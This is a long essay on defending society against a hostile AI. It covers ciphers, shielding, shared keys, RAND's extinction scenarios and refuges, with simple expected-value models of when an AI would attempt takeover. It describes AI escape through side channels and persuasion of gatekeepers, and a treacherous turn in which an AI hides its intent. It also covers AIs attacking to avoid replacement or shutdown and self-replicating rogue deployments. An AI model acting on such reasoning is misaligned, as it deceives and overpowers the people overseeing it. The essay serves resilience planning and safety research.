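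Ciphers are different because they are designed to produce gibberish if even one bit of the key is wrong, so an attacker gains nothing by getting most of the key right. But nobody has proved that the common ciphers have no shortcut, and mathematicians already know one that a large quantum computer could use against several of them.

### A code that no computer can break

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), Vermeer and Heitzenrater, also of RAND, try to turn an AI's limits into defences against it. They look for security primitives, which are building blocks whose strength rests on mathematics or physics. They hypothesise that such safeguards are feasible but do not promise a perfect defence. They aim to force the AI to spend more time and energy and to use methods that might fail or give it away.

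In their example, Alice sends Bob a message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. If AIvan can find keys stored on their computers, Alice and Bob move the keys offline and put shielding around their equipment. If AIvan might have a quantum computer, they switch to ciphers designed to withstand one. Their last resort is the one-time pad, a list of random numbers as long as the message, which they share in advance and use once.

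Suppose the message is 7294, the combination of a vault that holds a backup. Alice adds the digits of the pad, say 5819, one at a time and drops any tens. Seven plus five gives 2, two plus eight gives 0, and so on, so she sends 2003. Bob subtracts the same digits and gets 7294 back. AIvan sees only 2003. If the combination were 1111, the pad would have been 1992, and for each of the 10,000 possible combinations there is exactly one pad that produces 2003. All the pads are equally likely, so AIvan learns nothing about the combination from the intercepted digits. A faster computer would let AIvan list the 10,000 possibilities sooner but would not help identify the right one.

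This guarantee holds only if the pad is truly random, secret and never reused. If Alice used 5819 again to send the combination 3333, AIvan would see 8142. It could subtract one intercepted message from the other to get the difference between the two combinations, and if it ever discovered one combination, it could work out the other. The Soviet Union made this mistake in the 1940s when it issued some duplicate pads, which allowed American codebreakers to read part of its secret traffic.

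A one-time pad also doesn't protect data from being destroyed. If an attacker has a 0.2 chance of destroying a backup and an independent 0.2 chance of destroying the pad needed to read it, the chance of losing the data rises from 0.2 to 0.36. An AI that wants to stop people from recovering might be satisfied with a backup that nobody, including itself, can read.

### A room that no signal leaves

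Shielding is a physical counterpart of the one-time pad. A Faraday cage is a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, because the waves drive currents in the metal that cancel them. The field shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for every "skin depth" of metal it passes through. At one gigahertz, close to mobile phone frequencies, the skin depth of copper is about two thousandths of a millimetre. Copper foil a tenth of a millimetre thick is nearly 50 skin depths and lets through much less than a billionth of a billionth of the field. An AI cannot increase that fraction by choosing a cleverer message.

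An AI could signal at another frequency. The skin depth of copper is about nine millimetres for a magnetic field that alternates 50 times per second, so copper foil barely weakens such a field. Software inside the shielded room could slowly vary a computer's power use to send a weak signal to a sensor close enough outside. A signal might also escape through an unfiltered power cable or a badly fitting door.

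*From AGI to ASI* is about what an AI could become, while *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) considers how one might respond to a limit. It argues that an AI would probably not break the limit itself, and that a sufficiently intelligent one would more likely find unexpected ways to invalidate the assumptions behind the limit or the system that relies on it. A planner who installs a copper room should therefore put more effort into listing other ways in or out than into thickening the copper.

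### Breaches through people

Critics of RAND's approach say that human attackers already get past such safeguards. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the Stuxnet malware infected machines that were not connected to the internet. It adds that an AI could defeat a Faraday cage or a cipher by manipulating the people who use it. It also cites Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, in which he played a confined superintelligence and often persuaded a human gatekeeper to release him.

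Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that an AI could get round security protocols by persuading people, but argue that persuasion may fail and that each attempt increases the risk of detection. Defenders can make persuasion even less likely to succeed by requiring several people to approve an action. The commentary describes this as the stronger part of RAND's work, but questions whether defenders can reliably make the AI's chance of success tiny.

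One way to divide authority is a shared-secret scheme, in which several people each hold a piece of a key and a set number of them must combine their pieces to use it. Suppose five people hold pieces of the key to an encrypted backup. For each holder, the AI has a 0.2 chance of persuading them to hand over their piece and a 0.2 chance of making the piece unavailable when the defenders need it. All of these chances are independent.

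| Pieces needed to use the key | AI obtains the key | Defenders cannot restore the backup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

Requiring all five pieces protects a secret best but makes recovering from an attack hardest, so a key that launches a weapon should have different rules from one that restores a hospital's records, even against the same AI. The figures would be much worse if one forged order from a minister could persuade all five holders at once.

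If the AI needs all five people and approaches them one by one, at least one will almost certainly refuse and can warn the others. An AI that contacted thousands of such groups would probably succeed with a few, but a very large number of people could then report what it had tried. The defence works if those people know whom to tell and somebody acts on their reports before the AI has used what it gained.

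*Hardening against AI takeover* also raises two practical worries. The first is that a rapid jump in AI capability might not leave defenders enough time to reassess their security repeatedly, as Vermeer and Heitzenrater want. The second is the enormous number of things to protect. In the commentary's scenario, an AI kills 1 per cent of the world's population and frightens the rest into submission. To prevent that, people would have to secure weapons, food, water, power stations and self-driving cars, among much else. The commentary still argues that the work is worth attempting, because hardened infrastructure would protect against any hostile AI, whoever built it.

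### Respirators, distance and stored food

Some defences work about equally well however intelligent the attacker is. A high-grade respirator filter catches at least 99.97 per cent of particles about 0.3 micrometres across. Manufacturers test at that size because it is roughly the hardest to catch. Larger particles run into the filter's fibres, and smaller ones drift into them. An AI could redesign a virus so that no vaccine or drug worked against it, but the new genes would not help the particles carrying it get through the filter.

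A respirator's seal around the face is a weaker point than its filter. American workplace regulators assume that a half-mask respirator cuts exposure only tenfold, mostly because air leaks in at the edges. That figure also depends little on the attacker's intelligence, and a better mask or a hood supplied with filtered air can protect the wearer more.

Distance gives defenders time. The island of Tristan da Cunha in the South Atlantic has no airport and lies about 2,800 kilometres from Cape Town. A vessel travelling at 20 kilometres per hour would need almost six days to reach it, even if a very capable AI were steering. A large missile could cover the distance in less than half an hour, so the time defenders gain depends on which vehicles the attacker controls.

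Stored food is even more predictable. A hundred people need roughly 120 tonnes of grain for five years, and an attacker outside the store cannot make that grain less nourishing.

An attacker who can't weaken a defence can try to go around it. An AI could poison water instead of air, release a virus before anyone puts on a mask, or use a gas that passes through particle filters. It could sabotage the filter factories months in advance, or send out a false all-clear. It might also wait for stored food to run out. These methods still help the defenders in some ways, because they make the attack slower, require more physical work or depend on people believing a lie. A planner can also combine defences so that no single method avoids them all. For example, a community with respirators, its own well and a year's food would force the attacker to find a way around each.

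### RAND's three extinction scenarios

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Moon, tests the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, by looking for such a scenario. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. The collapse of civilisation did not count as extinction if some people survived.

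They first considered nuclear war and found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with it. The nine nuclear powers have a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to target everybody or to irradiate all the world's farmland. Vermeer says that even if the AI aimed them at the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

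Vermeer and his colleagues worried more about pathogens. If a disease infected everyone and killed 99.99 per cent, more than 800,000 people would still be alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 survivors, the disease would have to kill about 99.99994 per cent. But the team concluded that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 per cent lethality. The AI's main obstacle would then be the communities that isolated themselves, which it would have to infect or kill in some other way.

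The 800,000 survivors would be scattered at random, so many might never find one another. A city of a million people would have about 100 of them, while 19 out of 20 villages of 500 people would have none. Isolated communities that escaped infection would be better off, because their members would still have their neighbours, tools and skills.

In the third scenario, an AI deliberately heats the planet. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, but industry can make far more powerful greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatonnes of these, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND's report calls this a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of its hypothesis, though the RAND team could not say how AI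 would be instrumental in it. The AI would have to make the gases on a huge scale without anyone working out what they were for.

Vermeer and his colleagues conclude that an AI could cause extinction only if it had all of four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that pose the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
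- the ability to keep running without human maintenance

Vermeer considers it plausible that someone will build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, but he does not think this justifies halting AI development.

### Control before extinction

A month after RAND's report, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It objects first that an advanced AI would have no reason to confine itself to three methods that people have already thought of. Its more important objection is that conquerors usually begin by destroying the other side's ability or will to resist, rather than by killing everyone, and can then do as they like with the population. Once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

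The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of 9 million to surrender after losing, by the Observatory's calculation, about 0.01 per cent of its population. That figure leaves out the soldiers and civilians who had died in the previous days of fighting, and the German army was already well inside the country. The Dutch also regained their freedom five years later, largely because armies elsewhere were still fighting, whereas no outside army would remain if an AI had defeated everybody.

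A reader commented under the post that it changes the question, because RAND had deliberately asked only about ways of causing extinction. Vermeer's calculations answer the question he posed, but his list of requirements assumes that people resist throughout. An AI that already governed people would find most of the list much easier to meet, because it could order them to build the chemical plants and would have less need to hide the purpose.

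The RAND report acknowledges that an attacker could combine methods. The Sociable quotes it as saying that a pathogen might not need to be more than 99 per cent lethal if the AI also launched nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. A collapsed society would also be less able to withstand the next natural disaster.

A hostile AI could also attack the survivors again. If 800,000 people survived the first attack, a second that killed 99 per cent would leave 8,000, and a third that did the same would leave 80. Later attacks would probably be less effective, however, because the remaining survivors would tend to be the best hidden and the most suspicious. If the second attack killed 90 per cent and the third 50 per cent, 40,000 people would be left. The AI would also have to keep its factories and machines working between attacks.

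### Refuges and survivors

In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that refuges would rarely decide the outcome. A refuge makes the difference only if a catastrophe kills nearly everyone outside it and spares the people inside. Most disasters would either leave many survivors elsewhere or destroy the refuge too. Submarine crews, government bunkers and isolated peoples already provide some of the same protection.

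A refuge would be more likely to make a difference against a hostile AI than against a natural hazard, but the AI could also search for it through construction records, suppliers or the relatives of the people inside.

Here a physical limit works against the defenders. A hundred people at rest must give off about ten kilowatts of heat to survive, not counting the heat from their lamps and machines. Heat takes centuries to spread through 100 metres of rock, but an air shaft would immediately carry it to the surface, where an infrared camera might detect it. A refuge could avoid this by recycling its air and storing the heat in rock or water, but that would cost more and require more equipment that might break. It could also put its vent among natural hot springs to mask the heat.

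An AI that wanted every person dead would keep searching as long as it expected to find anyone, while an indifferent one might ignore people who couldn't interfere with it. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect even an indifferent superintelligence to kill everyone, because it would use the planet's energy and materials for its own purposes. Its factories could overheat the Earth even if the AI had no intention of harming a refuge.

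One reply is that such an AI would lose very little by sparing people if it could collect the rest of the Sun's light, because the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of it. If the AI cared about people even slightly, that might be enough for it to spare them. An AI that did not care about them at all would have no reason to give up even that much, unless it expected some benefit from keeping them alive. It might also want the Earth's materials long before it could build anything around the Sun. The dispute therefore depends mainly on whether a misaligned AI would retain some slight concern for people, which nobody can yet test in a superintelligence.

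Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish between human extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent human disempowerment, in which people lose all realistic means of regaining influence over the future. They point out that disempowerment could be permanent even if people stayed alive and prosperous, and that avoiding one of these outcomes does not show that people have avoided the others.

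A community of 5,000 on a remote island might live for centuries under an AI that had no interest in the island. If the islanders' descendants began to build radios and computers, the AI would have a reason to stop them, so they might be safe only while they stayed weak. To regain control, they would have to rebuild industry somewhere the AI wouldn't notice, or the AI would have to stop working.

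### Power, chips and repairs

An AI that killed the people who keep it running could stop working. In RAND's pandemic scenario, an AI uses drones to spray a virus over populated areas. The Sociable quotes the report as concluding that, once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

Electricity would probably fail first. A coal-fired power station typically has fuel for several weeks, and a gas-fired one depends on a pipeline that people have to maintain. Solar panels need no fuel and last for decades, but they require working cables, inverters and batteries. The computers would fail more slowly. If 5 per cent of an AI's servers broke down each year and nobody replaced them, 60 per cent would still work after ten years and about 8 per cent after fifty. New advanced chips would be very hard to make, because they depend on lithography machines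 from a single Dutch company, ASML, and on thousands of suppliers in many countries.

This dependence gives an AI a reason to keep some people alive, but less reason to leave them free. An AI that controlled money, food or weapons could pay or force technicians to maintain its power stations. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could hire people with money stolen from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges, and many of them might never learn who employed them. If they did learn, they could strike, sabotage the equipment, or shut down the infrastructure to contain the AI, though a shutdown would seriously harm everyone else who relies on it.

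The AI might also need fewer people and machines over time. Another RAND study warns that robotics and the most advanced AI are converging, and that this poses risks to national security. Robots that could mine ore, repair power lines and build more robots would remove the main obstacle in the extinction scenarios, but only if they could do every job the supply chain requires. One missing skill, such as repairing a particular pump, could stop the other work.

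Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that trend continued, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost a little under $1,000 in ten years, and an AI that now needs a large data centre could run on a modest amount of equipment with its own solar panels. They add that more advanced AIs may need much more computing power, especially against opponents that also use AI, so a small hidden copy might survive without being strong enough to win.

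An AI that knew it depended on people would have a good reason to delay an attack until robots could replace them. In the meantime it might look helpful, and people might build many of the robots.

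## Does resilience matter against an AI that is not yet strong enough to win?

Resilience has most to offer against an AI that could cause a catastrophe but could not dominate the world. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) calls the power to cause such harm a major strategic advantage. He defines it as enough superiority to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning a risk of serious damage worldwide and at least ten million deaths. Dominating the whole world would take what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

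### Major and decisive advantage

Dominating the world can be much harder than wrecking it. According to *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, domination may require a position that no existing or future attack could overturn. An AI that started a nuclear war and lost its own data centres would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one.

Sotala argues that an AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent. It could be mediocre at most things if it excelled at what he calls a crucial capability, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people. Even human intelligence is enough in some positions, since anyone who controls a nuclear arsenal could start a world war. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the book chapter he is summarising, adds that such capabilities could emerge anywhere between specialised near-term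 systems and superintelligence.

How much capability an AI needs to win depends on the defences it faces. A pathogen that would devastate a world without vaccine factories might do limited harm to one that has them, and a weapon that could have let an army conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to win a war today.

An AI can choose its method, so the takeover threshold is the capability it needs for the easiest one. Suppose that, on some common scale, an AI needs a capability of 10 to take over by cyberattack, 12 with a pathogen and 15 by manipulating people, so the threshold is 10. If defenders make a takeover by cyberattack four times as hard, the threshold rises only to 12, because the AI can use a pathogen instead. Stored food and a well-practised emergency government might make every method 50% harder. That would raise the threshold to 15, even though these measures protect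 far less against cyberattacks than the first defence does.

Some measures raise the takeover threshold without making a catastrophe less likely. Refuges might keep an AI from completing a conquest, but they wouldn't save the first ten million victims. If an AI needs a capability of 5 for a major advantage and 10 for a takeover, it has to double its capability once to get from the first to the second. If refuges and similar measures raise the takeover threshold to 40, it has to double three times. The world then spends longer with AIs that can do catastrophic harm but can't win, and the danger during that period depends on whether they attack.

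### How much time a higher threshold buys

If better defences multiply the capability needed for a takeover by k, and AI capability doubles every d months, the defences delay the date at which an AI could win by

delay = d × log₂(k)

where log₂(k) is the number of extra doublings the AI needs. A fourfold increase takes two doublings, so it buys 8 months if capability doubles every 4 months, and 14 months if it doubles every 7.

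| Increase in the capability needed | Delay if capability doubles every 4 months | Delay if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1 month | 2 months |
| 2 times | 4 months | 7 months |
| 4 times | 8 months | 14 months |
| 10 times | 13 months | 23 months |
| 1,000 times | 40 months | 70 months |

The top row is the example in which defenders quadrupled the difficulty of a cyberattack and left the other methods alone.

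These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how fast AI's power to take over is growing. Published doubling times in this range are for the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. An AI that can manage an eight-hour task instead of a four-hour one is not necessarily twice as hard to defend against. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months, but computing power contributes to capability rather than measuring it.

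The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. If AI systems sped up AI research so much that each doubling took half as long as the one before, starting at 4 months, a fourfold increase would add 6 months of delay instead of 8. No increase, however large, could then add more than 8 months, because 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ and so on never adds up to more than 8. Growth could not continue like this forever, but even a few such doublings would remove much of the expected delay.

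If AI capability grew at a steady rate, defenders would have to keep raising the threshold to hold it permanently out of reach. They would need to raise it by about 10 per cent a month if capability doubled every 7 months, and by about 19 per cent a month if it doubled every 4.

A single improvement can still bring a permanent gain if AI capability levels off. Suppose capability stops growing at 30 on the earlier scale. Raising the threshold from 10 to 20 would only postpone the danger, while raising it to 40 would remove the danger. A planner who doesn't know where capability will level off can't tell whether an improvement will remove the danger or only postpone it.

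The gain can also last if people use the time well. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for another kind of deterrence, in which states threaten one another to slow the development of AI. This deterrence is likely to be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving, but it gives researchers longer to solve the main technical problems. If they had a 2 per cent chance each month of finding a reliable way to keep AI under control, 14 extra months would give them about a 25 per cent chance of success, and 8 months about 15 per cent. If they made no progress, the delay would only postpone the takeover, although 14 more months of ordinary life for eight billion people would be worth having.

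### The choice between attacking and holding back

Resilience might also deter an AI from attacking. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, attempting a takeover is rational for an AI only if it sees some realistic chance of success. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that, for almost any goal, taking power from people has expected costs as well as benefits. If the costs are greater, we shouldn't expect the AI to try.

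Let p be the AI's chance of success, W the value it places on winning, and S the value it places on not trying. If failure is worth nothing to it, the AI should attempt a takeover when

p × W > S

Suppose an AI values winning at W = 100 and holding back at S = 30. With a 0.4 chance of success, it expects 40 from an attack, so it attacks. If resilience cuts that chance to 0.2, it expects only 20 and holds back. But if its developers are about to replace it with a model that has different goals, S might be only 5. The AI would then still attack with a 0.2 chance of success, and defenders would have to push that chance below 0.05 to deter it.

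Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that resilience can deter an AI, because high resilience and a credible plan for containing the AI make a takeover harder to plan. Containment could include shutting down networks or even power stations. Since such a shutdown might harm billions of people, an AI could reasonably doubt that any government would order one. Gruetzemacher therefore wants societies to prepare for the harm that emergency measures would do, especially by securing food supplies, so that leaders would be willing to use those measures.

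Such preparations could have a large deterrent effect. Suppose an AI would succeed half the time if leaders hesitated, but only one time in ten if they cut the power promptly. If it thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that they will act promptly, its chance of success is 0.4. Stored food and hospital generators would not stop a cyberattack, but if they raised its estimate to 75 per cent, its chance of success would fall to 0.2, which is low enough to deter the AI that values not trying at 30.

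Readiness to shut AIs down can also make an attack more attractive, as a simple model in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) helps to show. An AI earns a fixed reward at every step until people shut it down, and the chance of shutdown is the same at each step. The AI can instead give up some reward once to take over, then keep earning without risk of shutdown. Suppose the reward is 1 per step and the AI values each step 1 per cent less than the one before, so that running for ever is worth 100. If the chance of shutdown is 0.1 per cent per step, leaving people in charge is worth about 91 to the AI, and a takeover is worthwhile only if the AI gives up less than about 9 to achieve it. Raising the chance to 10 per cent reduces the value of leaving people in charge to about 9, so a takeover is worthwhile even if the AI must give up nearly 91.

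A threat therefore deters best if people carry it out only when the AI attacks. If the AI expects them to shut it down whatever it does, it has little to lose by attacking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a security dilemma in which people fear that AI will gain the upper hand, and AI expects that they may try to shut it down. Each side's precautions could then give the other more reason to strike first.

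People could reduce this danger by making peace worth more to the AI. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, suggest treating AIs as partners and giving them rights, at least if their goals neither favor nor oppose human welfare. In the calculation, raising S from 5 to 25 would deter an AI with a 0.2 chance of success, as would cutting that chance below 0.05. But an AI that people allow to keep running also has longer to prepare.

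Replying to critics of that paper, Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that people could deter an AI vastly more powerful than they are, since deterrence requires the two sides to be somewhat comparable in strength. If winning is worth 100 to an AI and losing is worth 0, an AI with a 0.95 chance of winning would hold back only if not trying were worth more than 95. Resilience is therefore mainly useful as a deterrent against an AI that is not yet strong enough to take over.

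The answer also depends on what the AI believes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face passed up an easy way to get full marks because they thought there was a check that did not exist. An AI could make the opposite mistake and overlook a defence that does exist. If it thinks its chance of winning is 0.4 when the real chance is 0.2, it will attack and probably lose, but the attack may still kill a great many people.

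### The treacherous turn

An AI that holds back today may only be waiting until it is strong enough to win. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes how people might come to trust such an AI. Early systems cause accidents, such as a driverless truck hitting oncoming traffic. As the systems get smarter, the accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more capable AI in isolation, where it cooperates and shows good judgment, so they let it out.

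In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI that cooperated while it was weak, and cooperated more as it got smarter, strikes without warning or provocation once it is strong enough. The earlier trend toward cooperation was real, but it came from AIs that had no chance of winning.

Suppose an AI values success at 100, failure at 0 and never trying at 30. It has a 0.2 chance of success now and expects a 0.6 chance in a year. If it has a 0.7 chance of still being in place and undetected by then, waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.6 × 100 = 42 and attacking now is worth 20, so it waits. If resilience halves its chance of success both now and later, waiting is worth only 21, and its best option is never to try. But if the defences lower only today's chance, waiting is still worth 42 and the AI still waits.

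Defenders facing such an AI would have no small failed attacks to learn from. They might raise the threshold, see no attacks for 14 months and then struggle to justify the cost of the backups. Brown and Cox's patient attacker poses the same problem, but an AI that grows stronger over time has even more reason to wait.

Bostrom describes versions of the treacherous turn that don't require the AI to plan for its own long-term survival. An AI might accept being switched off if it expects its developers to give the next model the same goals. It might even malfunction in some reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine it trust its successor more. Failure would then still have some value to the AI. If a failed attack were worth 25 because successors might carry on, an attempt with a 0.2 chance of success would be worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 25 = 40, and the AI that values not trying at 30 would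 no longer hold back.

In another version, the AI has no hidden aim at the start. Its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and at first it does this best by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it realises that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it is too weak to get away with this, it may hide the idea until nobody can stop it.

Waiting becomes less attractive if there are other AIs. Sotala considers two AIs that could each gain a decisive advantage if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to act first, so each has a reason to act when its own chance of winning is highest, even if that chance is slim. In the example above, suppose rivals reduce the AI's chance of still being able to attack next year from 0.7 to 0.3. Waiting is now worth 18, less than the 20 it expects from attacking at once. If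 not trying is also worth almost nothing to the AI, because a rival might win, it attacks now.

Gruetzemacher expects something similar from AIs that know their developers will soon replace them. He writes that these AIs may take significant risks if resilience has removed the easiest ways to gain a decisive advantage. Sotala adds that an AI might turn on its developers just to gain more freedom to act or to protect itself against stronger AIs, without aiming to rule the world.

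Such early attacks would give people warnings that they would not get before a treacherous turn, but the attacks could themselves do terrible harm. In a scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many AIs attack despite poor odds because they expect even worse odds later. Some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. More attempts also make it more likely that one succeeds. If ten AIs each had an independent 5 per cent chance of taking over, the chance of at least one success would be about 40 per cent. If resilience lowered each AI's chance to 2 per cent, the chance of at least one success would fall to about 18 per cent.

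Resilience would be useful in these wars even if it deterred nobody, because most attackers would be below the takeover threshold. It might also limit what Sotala calls global turbulence, in which institutions struggle and governments find it harder to coordinate and plan ahead. Such turbulence could allow the next rogue AI to do more harm.

An AI that waits must hide its intentions, and a higher threshold makes it hide them for longer. If inspectors had a 3 per cent chance of discovering them each month, an extra 14 months would add about a 35 per cent chance of discovery. The monthly figure is a guess, and it might be close to zero for an AI that understood the inspectors' methods. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it was in control.

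### Could postponing failure make it worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) that safety measures may do harm by postponing the first failure. They give the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, which might then kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

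Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen at some point. (In the paper, this means an event directly responsible for 10,000 or more deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

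Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is hard to believe. They say the reasoning does not apply to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

Many resilience measures mainly limit harm rather than prevent it. The paper calls such measures mitigation and accepts their ordinary forms. For example, developing an antiviral is a good idea if an AI is going to infect somebody with a deadly virus tomorrow. But the paper argues that mitigation is unlikely to do much about a final catastrophe, partly because it depends on fallible people and partly because repairing damage takes far more precision than causing it. It compares this to throwing a stone into a pond and then trying to undo the ripple.

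The comparison is less worrying for resilience than for a plan to prevent every disaster. A food store that feeds only half the people who would otherwise have starved is still well worth having. Protection has to be nearly perfect when a single failure would end everything, as it might with an AI above the takeover threshold.

Mitigation can also affect when failures happen. Deterrence by resilience, for instance, works by delaying attacks. Suppose that without it an AI would attack early and kill one million people, while with it the first attack comes when AI is four times as capable. If the death toll grows in proportion to capability, the later attack would kill four million people without resilience, so resilience would have to save more than three in four of them for fewer people to die than in the early attack. If the toll grows with the square of capability, the later attack would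 kill 16 million, and resilience would have to save more than 15 in 16. Whether deterrence reduces deaths therefore depends on how fast the toll grows with capability, which nobody knows.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that mitigation could make things worse even if it left the average date of failure unchanged, because it could make very early and very late failures more likely. If the damage equals the square of the number of years before failure, a failure certain to come in year 5 does 25 units of damage, while one equally likely to come in year 2 or year 8 does 34 on average.

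However, the size of the first failure is a poor measure of the overall outcome. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. If we save it, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but the total falls from 432,000 to 430,000, so of course we should save it. The paper replies that with AI the later disasters are not certain, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself.

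*AI Survival Stories* develops this reply in its Crucial Scenario, in which a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the old technology and destroys humanity. The shock of losing the city might have led to a ban. The paper notes that airship development ended after the Hindenburg disaster, and that the accident at Three Mile Island made nuclear reactors harder to build although it injured nobody. However, cars remain legal even though they kill more than a million people a year.

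In theory, the benefit of a warning can outweigh the harm from almost any smaller disaster. Suppose an accident would kill 100,000 people, AI would otherwise have a 20 per cent chance of killing all eight billion, and a ban would remove that risk. The accident would then save lives on average if it raised the chance of a ban by more than one in 16,000. But nobody could measure so small an effect, or even tell whether it was positive, because a disaster might produce global turbulence instead of a ban, and frightened governments might rush to build stronger AIs for their own protection.

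Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne want people to be ready to press for a ban after an accident, which they call accident leveraging. They do not recommend causing accidents, and they think a near-accident might be enough. Resilience fits this approach better than prevention does because it leaves the failure visible. If an AI wipes the records of every hospital in a country and the staff restore them from tapes within two days, everyone still knows the attack happened. Resilience may weaken the warning by making the disaster milder, but more people survive to act on it.

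A reader of a forum post about the paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne objected that they overlook the main safety measure many people propose, pausing AI development. A pause is more like persuading the climber to stop than giving her chalk. A higher takeover threshold would give governments more time to agree on a pause, though it might also make one seem less urgent.

If people felt safer, investors might also put more money into AI and speed up its development. Suppose AI has to double its capability four times to reach the takeover threshold, which takes 28 months at one doubling every 7 months. Resilience that quadruples the threshold raises this to six doublings, or 42 months. If the extra money then shortened the doubling time to 4 months, AI would reach the higher threshold after 24 months, 4 months earlier than without the added resilience. The resilience would delay AI from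 reaching the threshold overall only if the doubling time stayed above about 4.7 months.

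## What can be recovered after a partial takeover?

An AI too weak to take over the world might still capture and hold part of it. How much people could then recover depends on what the AI holds, what it needs to keep running, and whether people can stop it from undoing their repairs.

### Three forms of partial takeover

An AI might spread copies of itself over stolen or rented computers. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed in tests that language models can already break into other machines and set up working copies there without human help. People would still control almost everything, including governments, power stations and most of the world's computers. The copies would need electricity, fairly powerful chips and network connections. Rented machines also cost money, so cloud companies and banks could cut off many copies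 by checking their customers' identities, but this would not affect copies on stolen machines. Gruetzemacher describes swarms of moderately capable agents that would be hard to remove because they are everywhere, copy themselves and adapt to avoid detection.

An AI might instead control one company or state agency while most of the staff carried on as usual. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the study concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. An AI that went much further and controlled a whole company would still depend on the company's data centres, its electricity supplier, and staff who followed forged instructions.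 People outside the company would still control the courts, banks and police, and would know which buildings to disconnect. A state agency could be harder to deal with, because its orders would have legal force and outsiders might not know which ones came from the AI.

Controlling infrastructure, such as a region's water and power systems, would give an AI more to bargain with. People would still have the pipes, switches and engineers, and could run some of the equipment by hand, as the Ukrainian companies did in 2015. The AI would depend on the remote controls, and perhaps on people's reluctance to turn them off. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation with the legal authority and physical access to stop a system can still find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative.

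People may not know at first that an AI is responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who was behind the attack, because the international response would depend on the answer.

### Repairs under continuing attack

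After a storm, crews and supplies come from regions it missed. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) warns that an AI-enabled attack could cause crises in many regions at once, so communities might have to rely largely on themselves. An AI might also attack again because someone has repaired the power lines, which a storm would not do.

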